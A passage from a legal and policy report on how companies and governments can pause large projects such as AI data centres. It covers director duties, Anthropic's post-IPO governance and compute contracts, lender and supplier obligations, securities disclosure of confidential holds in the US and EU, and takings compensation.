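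Laster first asked whether the agreement was an internal governance arrangement or an outside commercial contract. Sidley (2024) explains that if it was commercial, the inquiry ended there. This distinction is necessary because almost every large contract limits what a board can do later. McCarter & English lists some of the factors he used. A commercial contract is more likely to have a limited term or a right to terminate, while a governance arrangement may last indefinitely. A party usually enforces a governance arrangement by asking a court to make the board act or refrain from acting. Akin Gump's *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists* reports that Laster held that governance limits of this kind belong in the company's charter.

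Many companies had similar agreements, so Delaware's legislature responded within months. A new section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company make such contracts with "current or prospective" shareholders despite section 141(a). Baker Donelson notes that the contract may include only terms that the charter could lawfully contain. Directors still owe their usual duties when they decide whether to sign or perform the contract.

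On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after Moelis signed the agreement. The court held that the terms were at most "voidable". Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* explains that a voidable contract can operate until someone challenges it. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. Laster's test may therefore still guide judges when a company signs a contract with someone who is not a shareholder, such as a safety inspector.

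A Delaware company has several ways to promise a future stop.

| Method | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | The company alone | The company can change it |
| Service contract with an inspector | The board and the inspector | A broad, open-ended power to stop work may look like a governance arrangement |
| Contract under section 122(18) | The board and a shareholder | No court appears to have tested one for safety stops |
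| Charter amendment | The board and a shareholder vote | Shareholders may refuse, and a later vote can reverse it |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would give an outside inspector the power to order a stop. Such a contract is safest legally if it is short-term and easy to terminate, but a board could then terminate it as soon as the inspector ordered a stop. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year contract that ties each stop to a specific failed test, limits it to 90 days and does not let the company terminate the contract while a stop is in force.

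Another solution is for a shareholder to sign a contract under section 122(18) that requires the consent of the inspector, who need not own any shares. The foreign investor in the hypothetical data centre could sign such a contract because it holds a 20% stake, though the contract might attract a CFIUS review if it gave the investor influence over the site.

### Public benefit corporations and British companies

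A Delaware public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and that purpose. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Directors of such a company can therefore justify a pause partly by the pause's benefit to the public, a justification that is risky for directors of an ordinary company under *eBay*.

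Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the law gives the public no way to demand a pause. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

In the UK, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. They must also consider the long term, employees, suppliers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. Courts leave it to directors to weigh these factors. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental group with 27 shares in Shell, sue the company's directors over their climate strategy.

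British law is also clearer about advance promises. Directors must exercise independent judgement, but under section 173 they do not breach this duty by following an agreement the company properly made that restricts their future discretion. In *Fulham Football Club v. Cabra Estates* (1992), the directors had promised not to oppose a landowner's plans to redevelop the club's ground, in return for payments to the club. They later wanted to support a rival plan, but the Court of Appeal held them to the promise. A British board could probably sign a contract with a safety inspector on the same basis, if it believed at the time that the contract was good for the company.

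### Who could pause Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a public share sale that closed on 20 November, describes a structure that separates ownership from control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). The general shareholder vote elects the other three, and a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of that vote. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote.

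| Who | Formal power | Role in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Board of seven | Oversees the company and its managers | Can order or end a pause by majority vote |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | Cannot order a pause, but can replace directors who refuse one |
| Founders | 50.1% of the general vote | Choose only three directors, but two founders run the company day to day |
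| Public shareholders | A share of the other 49.9% | Normally cannot approve or block a pause |
| Amazon and Google | No general vote | Can rely on their contracts with Anthropic |

All seven directors owe the same duties, whoever elected them. The four the trust elects could vote for a pause against the founders' wishes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence comes mainly through its choice of directors.

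According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026) describes one exception in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the ordinary shares. Public shareholders could also sue over a pause if they owned enough stock, but they would have to show more than lost profit.

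The trust is less secure than its four seats suggest. Under its original terms, a supermajority of investors could end it, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Under the new terms, the founders can overrule it with the employees' support, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow its development alone and will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic's board therefore has unusual legal freedom to pause, but the company's business plan gives it strong reasons not to.

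### What the company would still owe its suppliers

A voluntary pause does not release a company from its contracts. Many computing contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out when Anthropic can leave its largest computing contracts, and Sean gives the minimum for Google from a later version of the filing.

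| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
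| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Even the SpaceXAI contracts would be expensive to leave. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, so a 90-day notice period would cost roughly $9.3 billion.

A pause limited to training new models would waste less than these figures suggest. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion to serve customers. It could use some of the machines left idle by a pause to serve customers if there were enough demand. It also expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September, so it could probably afford a short pause.

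A longer pause could affect Anthropic's financing. Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets, and Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If a pause reduced revenue or delayed those milestones, Anthropic might lose access to that money when the company needed it most.

### Lenders and default

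A construction loan usually sets deadlines and requires the borrower to report delays and ask permission before changing the project. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse to lend more, demand immediate repayment and eventually take the site. The borrower's other loans may contain cross-default clauses, which let those lenders act too. These terms often apply whatever the reason for the delay, so directors should ask for a waiver before they announce a pause. A lender has some reason to agree, because a half-built data centre is poor security, but it may charge a fee.

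The lender may have no contract with the company that pauses. Cravath describes a reported loan of about $3.4 billion to an investment vehicle that planned to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If xAI stopped paying rent, the vehicle might be unable to repay its lenders.

Creditors gain further rights if the pause makes the company insolvent. Under *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf. British directors must consider creditors' interests earlier, once they know or ought to know that insolvency is probable.

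### Does a government order excuse the company?

Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when a listed event outside its control prevents it from performing. These events often include government orders, but the clause may not excuse payments. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an Illinois bankruptcy court excused a restaurant from up to 75% of its rent after the state banned indoor dining, because the clause in its lease covered government orders. The restaurant still owed the rest because it could use its kitchen for takeaways. In New York, the clothing chain Gap had to pay full rent for a shop it had closed, partly because the clause in its lease did not excuse rent.

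Without such a clause, American sales law excuses a seller that delivers late because it obeyed a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. Buyers are harder to excuse, because an order to stop building does not prevent them from paying. The hypothetical data centre's owner, which owes $9 billion for equipment, would have to argue that the order had destroyed the purpose of its purchases, and a 90-day interruption probably would not be enough.

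A long interruption might end a contract. In 1916 the British government ordered a contractor to stop building a reservoir and sell its equipment for the war effort. In *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr* (1918), the House of Lords held that the interruption had ended the contract, even though it allowed extra time for delays of any kind.

A company that pauses voluntarily can't use any of these excuses, so a board willing to pause may prefer an order. But if the company asks the authority for one, its suppliers will argue that it caused its own difficulty.

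### What a pension fund asked TotalEnergies

In March 2026 the French energy company TotalEnergies agreed to give up its US offshore wind leases for about $1 billion in federal money, roughly what it had paid for them (covered in the section on paying for a roll-back). On 6 May the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund that owned shares in TotalEnergies, wrote to the company about the decision. The letter appears in Walker's *Billion-Dollar Deals to Quit Offshore Wind Leases Ignite Investigations and Investor Alarm*, an account from an environmental group that opposes the deal.

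The fund asked whether the board had independently assessed the risk of exchanging long-term, fixed-price wind contracts for more volatile gas investments. It also asked how the board had assessed the legal risks and what it planned to do if the deal were overturned. The Financial Times reported that the fund was threatening to sell its shares. At the company's annual meeting on 29 May, another shareholder asked whether the decision was "political in nature". According to Walker, the company cited regulatory constraints and its investment priorities but did not explicitly deny a political element.

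The fund's questions are the ones a shareholder's lawyer would ask about any decision to abandon or delay a project. A board can answer them much more convincingly if it considered them before it decided. The fund did not accuse the directors of breaching a legal duty, however, and French rather than Delaware law governs those duties.

### A board paper for the invented project

Suppose a safety agency with no power to stop the hypothetical data centre asks its owner to pause for 90 days and test the site's power controls. The pause would cost $270 million. The company's engineers estimate a 10% chance that, if work continues, a fault will cost the company $4 billion. The expected cost of the fault is therefore $400 million, so the pause appears to save $130 million.

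That result assumes the pause removes the risk completely. The tests might miss the fault, or the engineers might be unable to fix it in time.

| Chance of the loss after the pause | Expected loss avoided | Gain or loss after paying for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 million | $130 million gain |
| 3.25% | $270 million | Break-even |
| 5% | $200 million | $70 million loss |
| 8% | $80 million | $190 million loss |

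A pause that halved the risk would therefore cost, on average, $70 million more than it saved. The directors could still choose it, because the business judgment rule does not require them to follow an expected-value calculation. They might reasonably accept that cost to reduce the chance of a loss that could bankrupt the company.

The minutes should show that the directors received the engineers' report before the meeting, asked where the 10% came from and heard from anyone who disagreed with it. They should record any conflicts of interest, such as an executive's bonus that depends on the opening date, and how the board dealt with them. They should explain why the pause benefits the company, which cheaper options the board considered, when work will resume and who can extend the pause. If the company decided without any understanding with its rivals, the minutes should record that, because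 a joint pause raises antitrust problems. Shareholders with a proper purpose can often obtain board minutes under Delaware law. In *Marchand*, the court treated the lack of food safety discussions in the minutes as evidence against the directors.

The calculation also omits the loan. If 60 days without construction put the company in default, the lender could demand repayment a month before a 90-day pause ended. Up to $15 billion is at risk, so a 0.9% chance that the default would end the project could outweigh the $130 million gain. The board should get a waiver from the lender before pausing, or hold back only new spending while crews continue work that the tests do not affect.

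The pause could cost more if customers leave, and the fault could cost more to repair if it is discovered later. The $4 billion covers only the company's own loss. If the fault could black out a nearby town, the calculation would leave out the residents' losses unless the company expected to pay for them. Directors of a public benefit corporation would still have to weigh that harm. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company could also consider it, but they should record how it might affect the company, for example through lawsuits or lost permits.

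## Telling investors about a hold

A board that accepts a hold must also decide what to tell investors. The authority may want it to tell them nothing. Secrecy gives officials time to check an intelligence report without alerting the people it concerns, and it spares the company a fall in its share price over a suspicion that may prove groundless. But anyone who buys shares in the meantime pays a price that doesn't reflect the hold. If the authority then cancels the project, those buyers suffer a loss that insiders could have foreseen.

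US securities law lets a listed company withhold information unless a specific rule requires disclosure, while EU law requires prompt disclosure unless the company meets the conditions for delay. A company can therefore keep a hold confidential more easily under US law, though usually not for long.

### Judging whether a hold is material

Information is material in US law if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That is hard to judge when nobody knows how the hold will end. The Supreme Court addressed this kind of uncertainty in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to merge. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. The Court said that materiality depends on the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company, not on whether talks have reached a fixed stage.

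A 30-day hold on the hypothetical data centre's last $5 billion would cost $90 million. Whether the hold will turn into a roll-back matters more to investors, because a roll-back puts up to $15 billion at risk. If the stock market values the company at $30 billion, a 1% chance of a roll-back brings the expected loss, including the cost of the hold, to $240 million, or 0.8% of the company's value. A 10% chance brings it to $1.59 billion, or 5.3%. Accountants often use 5% as a rough threshold for materiality, but the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) staff have warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone. Directors who think there is a serious chance of cancellation should assume that the hold is material, even if the 30 days themselves cost little.

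### What US law requires a company to report

The federal securities laws contain no general duty to publish everything material. They require a company to file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events. An order to stop work is not one of those events, but it could easily lead to three that are.

The first is ending a material contract early, though talks about ending it do not count. The second is a material impairment, which a company must report once its board or authorised officers conclude that accounting rules require a large write-down. If they reach that conclusion while preparing the next periodic report, the company can wait and disclose it there. A month's hold would rarely require a write-down, but a roll-back almost certainly would. The third is a default or similar trigger that makes a material debt payable early.

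Disclosure is harder to avoid in quarterly and annual reports, where management must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's results or finances. A serious hold still in force on the filing date will usually qualify.

Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, bans selective disclosure. A company that gives material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must also publish it, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly afterwards if it was accidental. The rule allows a company to tell its regulator, its lawyers and any shareholder who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The foreign investor with 20% of the invented company should therefore sign such an agreement before hearing about the hold.

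The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq go further than the SEC and tell listed companies to release material news promptly, with some exceptions for confidential matters. The exchanges enforce these rules themselves, and investors generally cannot sue under them.

### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits untrue statements and statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether the rule also covers saying nothing. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for it. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its reports, and when it later announced a fall in storage business, its shares dropped by about 41%.

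The Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a "pure omission", even if the company should have reported the fact as a known trend. They can still sue over a half-truth. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

*Macquarie* protects a company under a confidential hold less than it may appear to, because large companies are rarely silent about their largest projects. If an executive says that construction is "on schedule" while an order forbids the next round of spending, investors can sue over that statement. A standard warning that regulators "could" delay the project is also misleading if one already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for telling them that its risks had not materially changed when it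 had already discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle.

Misleading investors about a hold could cost a company more than the hold itself. Suppose investors buy 5% of the invented company's shares after a false reassurance and still own them when the shares fall 16% on the news. If the company was worth $30 billion, those investors lose $240 million, while the 30-day delay costs $90 million. To recover their loss, they would have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the truth about the hold caused the fall.

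The SEC can still act against a company that omits a required item from a report. *Macquarie* also does not protect a company that is selling shares to the public, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it liable for omitting required facts from its registration statement, even if it did not intend to deceive.

### Changes the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC's current leaders want companies to disclose less. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that Chairman Paul Atkins called for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, based on financial materiality. The agency is reviewing Regulation S-K, which contains the rule on known trends, and asked for comments by 13 April, according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*. Regulatory & Compliance's *Disclosure Reform* notes that on 19 May the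 SEC proposed letting many more companies give scaled-down disclosure.

Another proposal matters more for holds. Mealey's *SEC Proposes Amendments To Allow Semiannual Reporting By Companies On New Forms* (2026) reports that companies could choose to report every six months instead of every quarter. They would file one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S and one annual report, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). A 30-day hold that starts on a random day has about a one-in-three chance of overlapping with a quarterly filing date, and about a one-in-six chance if the company reports twice a year. An authority could more easily fit a quiet hold between reports, but the company would still have to avoid half-truths whenever it spoke.

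### Prompt disclosure in the EU

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price if published.

Under EU law, an uncertain future event can be precise enough to count as inside information. In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), which concerned the early departure of the carmaker's chief executive, the EU's highest court asked whether the event had a realistic prospect of occurring. It held that a large potential effect on the share price could not make up for a low probability, whereas *Basic* roughly allows that trade-off. The difference matters less for a hold than for a possible roll-back, because a hold order the company has already received is no longer uncertain.

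A company may delay publication on its own responsibility if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, the information does not conflict with what it last told the public on the subject, and it can keep the information confidential. Once it publishes, it must tell its regulator about the delay and justify it in writing, although some countries require the justification only on request.

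The second condition is new. It replaced a vaguer test of whether delay would mislead the public, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's consultation paper *MAR Guidelines on delay in the disclosure of inside information* (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) give eight examples of information that conflicts with a company's public statements, including information that a project will miss a deadline the company has announced. The company must compare the withheld information with its interviews, podcasts, social media posts and advertising as well as its formal filings.

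Holds on many large projects can't be kept secret, because developers like to announce opening dates. If a 30-day hold pushes the opening past the announced date, and the delay is likely to affect the share price significantly, the company has to disclose it. An authority that wants secrecy should find out early what the company has promised in public.

### Is a hold only a step in a longer process?

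Companies used to have to consider whether each stage of a long negotiation or approval was inside information, which they had to publish or formally delay publishing. Since 5 June 2026, they only have to publish the final event in a "protracted process", as long as they keep the earlier steps confidential. According to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation*, the Commission's list of 35 such processes appeared in the Official Journal on 16 July and took effect three days later.

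The list does not mention a temporary order to stop work, but it covers three similar events: an authority's withdrawal of a licence, its final decision after an investigation, and a precautionary measure in court proceedings. In each case the company must publish as soon as possible after it receives the decision, even if it can appeal. Jones Day's *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* (2026) notes that a company's own application for a licence is also on the list, so a process can involve disclosures at both its start and its end.

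A company that wanted to stay silent would argue that the hold is like a step in an investigation, because officials have not finished their review and the final event is their decision. This argument has some force if the order only forbids something the company was not about to do.

The comparison with a precautionary measure is usually better. A court grants such a measure before deciding the case, yet the Commission lists the decision on the measure as a final event. A hold also binds the company while the main decision is pending. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) also describes a protracted process as one in which the company performs at least some of the steps, so an order that arrives without warning looks more like a single event. The Commission lets companies reason by analogy from the list, but they must be able to justify the result to their regulator.

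The Listing Act's change therefore helps an authority most before it issues an order. Officials and the company can discuss concerns for weeks, and the company can usually treat those talks as an intermediate step. The Act does not apply in the UK, so a company listed in London may also have to consider earlier steps.

### How a government can lawfully delay disclosure

In 2023 the SEC began requiring companies to report a material cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC recognised that a report could sometimes help the attackers or expose others to the same attack, so the rule lets a company wait if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another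 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify up to 60 more days. After those 120 days, only the SEC can allow more time.

Under the Justice Department's guidelines, approval for a delay depends on whether publishing the news would create the risk, not on whether the attack itself is dangerous. In April 2024, hackers stole call records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, and the company used the procedure. The department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July.

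This exception covers one item on one form. The Attorney General could not use it to conceal a hold on a data centre, unless perhaps the hold was part of the response to a cyberattack. Even then, the company could not make misleading statements about other subjects. But the rule is a good model for a gating regime, because it names one senior official, requires a written finding about the harm that disclosure would cause, and sets time limits.

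A second route is classification. Under long-standing SEC rules, companies must leave classified information out of their filings. If an intelligence agency has classified the reason for a hold, the company can omit the reason. Omitting the consequences will be harder, because construction delays and the cost of idle crews are ordinary business facts.

An agency needs a statute to order a company to keep quiet about a hold, just as BOEM needed one to stop construction. Courts are also very suspicious, under the First Amendment, of orders that forbid speech in advance. A statute expressly allows the FBI to forbid a company to reveal that it has received a national security letter, which is a demand for customer records. Even so, a federal appeals court held in *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008) that the government must go to court to justify the secrecy if the recipient objects.

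An agency also cannot excuse a company from securities law by asking it to stay quiet, because only Congress or the SEC can create an exemption. A letter from an official might make the company's motives look better in court, but the company would still have known that its statement was incomplete. Any confidentiality agreement should therefore allow disclosures that the law requires.

Even when CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, is examining a deal, the companies involved are free to talk about it. In March 2018, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm, a chip designer, to postpone its annual meeting by 30 days while it examined a hostile bid from Broadcom. Qualcomm announced the order the next day.

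EU law gives public authorities a more direct role. In its February 2026 consultation, ESMA proposed that an authority's order to keep information confidential could be a legitimate reason to delay disclosure, if the authority, whether inside or outside the EU, has the legal power to issue it. Its example was a defence ministry that wants to conceal a contract on national security grounds. In ESMA's *SMSG advice MAR Guidelines on delayed disclosure* (2026), a stakeholder group suggested adding pending regulatory inquiries as well.

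ESMA finalised its guidelines in October with five new reasons for delay, according to AiSeek's *ESMA adds five new legitimate interests for delayed disclosure under MAR* (2026). The guidelines are indicative, so a company can argue for a reason not listed. But a legitimate reason satisfies only the first of the three conditions for delay. If the information leaks, or conflicts with the company's last announcement, a defence ministry's order does not make the delay lawful under the regulation. The company would then have two conflicting legal duties, so the authority should resolve that conflict before it issues the order.

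### Officials who trade or leak

People in the government and the company who know about a confidential hold could trade on that information by selling the company's shares or buying a competitor's.

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and federal employees owe a duty not to use non-public information from their jobs for private profit. An official who trades on knowledge of a planned hold therefore risks prosecution for insider trading. A separate criminal law generally bars federal employees from decisions that would affect their investments, so an official with shares in the company or its rivals should not work on the hold.

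Leaks are harder to punish. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a person who passes on inside information commits insider trading only if he breaches a duty for personal benefit. An official who tells a reporter about the hold because he disagrees with it probably gets no such benefit, though he may break other confidentiality rules.

Prosecutors tried a different approach in *United States v. Blaszczak*. A government employee told a consultant about planned cuts to Medicare payments before they were public, and the consultant passed the information to a hedge fund, which traded on it. The jury acquitted the defendants of ordinary insider trading but convicted them of other frauds, which did not require proof of a personal benefit. In 2022 an appeals court threw out those fraud convictions because an agency's confidential plans for a regulation are not its "property". An agency's confidential plans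 for a hold would probably not be its property either.

The EU rules are stricter. They apply to anyone who has inside information because of their job, and they prohibit passing it on except in the normal course of that job. Prosecutors and regulators do not have to show that the official gained anything.

An authority can reduce the risk by telling few people, recording who knows and when they learned, and forbidding them to trade in the company, its main suppliers and its competitors. The record also helps the authority investigate if the share price moves before an announcement.

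### How Ørsted told the market

Ørsted's shares trade in Copenhagen, so the EU rules applied when BOEM stopped Revolution Wind on Friday 22 August 2025. Ørsted published *Revolution Wind receives offshore stop-work order* (2025), a notice it marked as inside information, at 1.52 on Saturday morning in Denmark, still Friday evening in the United States. Investors had the weekend to read it before trading resumed.

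In the notice, Ørsted said who had issued the order, what it stopped, and that the project was complying. It described the wind farm as 80% complete, with 45 of 65 turbines installed. The company said it was considering legal action and talks with the agencies, and still aimed to start commercial operation in the second half of 2026. It did not estimate the financial loss. It said it was still assessing the effects and told investors to wait for further announcements.

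The notice also mentioned American jobs, shipbuilding and the number of homes the project would power. EU law forbids companies from combining inside information with marketing, so a cautious lawyer might have cut that paragraph.

The timing was especially bad for Ørsted because it had announced a plan on 11 August to sell new shares to existing shareholders. Offshore Engineer's *US Halts Revolution Wind Project* (2025) put the planned sale at $9.4 billion. The order surprised investors, according to S&P Global's *Stop-work order for Orsted's Revolution Wind project surprises market* (2025), and the shares fell sharply on Monday. Largue's *US Government stops work on Ørsted's Revolution Wind project* (2025) reported a fall of 16% to a record low of 179 kroner.

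Ørsted had about 420 million shares at the time, so that fall took roughly $2.2 billion off its market value. The company owned only half of Revolution Wind, on which the partners had spent or committed about $5 billion. Investors were probably also worried about the share sale and Ørsted's other American projects, so the fall does not measure the expected loss on Revolution Wind alone.

If BOEM had persuaded Ørsted to keep the order secret, the company could not safely have sold any shares, because buyers would have had a strong legal claim once the news came out. Ørsted disclosed the order, so it could go ahead with the sale, and it raised 60 billion kroner that autumn.

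### What AI companies' listing documents say

AI companies that sell shares to the public face the same problem. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, disclosed in its 2024 listing document that CFIUS was reviewing an investment by G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras could not have left out the review, because it affected one of its main investors and customers. The review delayed the listing, and CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025.

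Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing that some of its computing contracts depend on regulatory approvals. If an authority had already imposed a material hold, that general warning would not have been enough, and Anthropic would have had to amend the filing or postpone its share sale.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must also report on Form 8-K and in periodic reports. If it decided to pause, investors would compare its announcement with the filing, which Mowshowitz reads as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Changing its position would not be fraud, but the company would need to stop repeating the old position once its board adopted a new one.

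Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI laboratories keep a record of each major safety decision and publish a summary. Governments could classify a record's contents but never its existence. A similar compromise for holds would protect the intelligence behind an order while letting investors know that the company is under one.

### A confidential 30-day hold on the invented project

Suppose that on a Monday a federal agency orders the hypothetical company not to commit its last $5 billion for 30 days, and asks it to keep the order secret. Work under existing contracts continues. The hold is material, no special exemption applies, and the company has agreed to confidentiality except where the law requires disclosure. The right-hand column assumes that the company's shares trade in the EU and that the agency has a legal power to require secrecy.

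| Day | What happens | US rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order arrives | Silence is lawful; the company should stop buying back shares and bar insiders from trading | Silence is lawful only if the company meets all three conditions for delay; it is unlawful if the hold breaks a published deadline |
| 4 | The chief executive speaks at a conference | "No comment" is lawful; "on schedule" is a half-truth | "On schedule" conflicts with the secret, so the company must publish |
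| 8 | The company tells its 20% investor | Lawful if the investor first agrees to confidentiality | Lawful if the company has a proper business reason and the investor must keep the secret |
| 10 | The board ends a material equipment contract | Form 8-K is due by day 16 | A notice about the contract is due as soon as possible after the decision |
| 17 | A newspaper reports the hold accurately | Federal law does not generally require a reply, but the stock exchange may demand one | Silence becomes unlawful |
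| 22 | The company files its quarterly report | Silence becomes unlawful if the hold is a known uncertainty likely to have a material effect | EU law requires only half-yearly reports, but any report the company publishes must be consistent with the delay |
| 30 | The agency lifts the hold | The next report must cover the $90 million cost if it is material | The company must publish if the information could still move the share price |

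In the United States, the company could lawfully stay silent from day 1 to day 30 if there was no report, leak or cancelled contract in that time and no executive answered a question about the schedule. In the EU, it could do so only if it also had never announced an opening date that the hold will make it miss. If the agency extends the hold, the company has to judge materiality again, because an extension makes a roll-back more likely.

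A short notice on the first day avoids most of these risks. It could read:

> A federal agency has ordered us not to commit new spending to our data centre for 30 days while it completes a review. We are complying, and work under existing contracts continues. We expect the delay to cost about $90 million. We do not yet know whether the review will lead to further restrictions.

If the company has published an opening date that it now expects to miss, it must also disclose the expected delay. It does not have to reveal the agency's evidence or predict the outcome. The agency can help by agreeing on the wording in advance and delivering the order after trading closes on a Friday, so that investors can read the notice before trading resumes.

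## Paying for a roll-back

A government that lawfully ends a project may still have to compensate the owner. The wind developers argued that BOEM's stop-work orders were unlawful and asked judges to lift them. An owner that claims compensation instead lets the order stand and argues that the public should bear the cost.

In the United States, the owner may have to choose which claim to bring first. Claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot hear a case if the owner already has a suit over the same facts pending in another court. An owner that wants to save its project will normally seek an injunction first and postpone the claim for money, which it has six years to file.

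### When a restriction becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The government almost always has to pay when it takes possession of property, but usually does not when it only restricts what the owner may do with it.

The Supreme Court distinguished seizing a business from ordering it to stop in two cases arising from the Second World War. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to avert a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Court made it cover losses that one company suffered under government control. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to mines producing metals for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied the owners compensation because the government had not occupied the mines or used their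 equipment. An order to stop building a data centre looks more like the gold mine order than the seizure, although the Court also relied on the special demands of war when it ruled against the gold mine owners.

A restriction can still be a taking if it is severe enough. The main test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station. The Court weighed the economic effect on the owner, how far the restriction upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. On the third factor, a rule that spreads burdens across many owners is easier to defend than one that resembles a physical invasion. The owner lost because it could still run the station at a reasonable profit and transfer some of its unused building rights to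 nearby sites.

Courts compare the loss with the value of the whole property, and owners rarely win unless they have lost most of that value. An owner has a stronger case on the second factor if they hold a vested right and have spent heavily in reliance on it. A roll-back late in construction is therefore much more likely to require payment than a refusal at an early approval stage.

An owner can avoid this balancing if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of its land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots before the state banned building on them. The Court held that a total loss is a taking unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. This rule will seldom help the owner of a data centre, whose land has other uses. The Court also remarked that owners of movable property should expect that new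 regulation might make it worthless, which weakens the position of a company that has invested mostly in chips.

### Temporary bans and lost orders

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the planning agency had stopped most construction on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote rules to keep the lake clear. The owners argued that they had suffered a total loss for those 32 months. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. It held that courts should apply the *Penn Central* factors to such bans, and added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

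A 90-day hold is unlikely to be a taking. But if an order is a taking, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even if the government later withdraws it (*First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Los Angeles County*, 1987).

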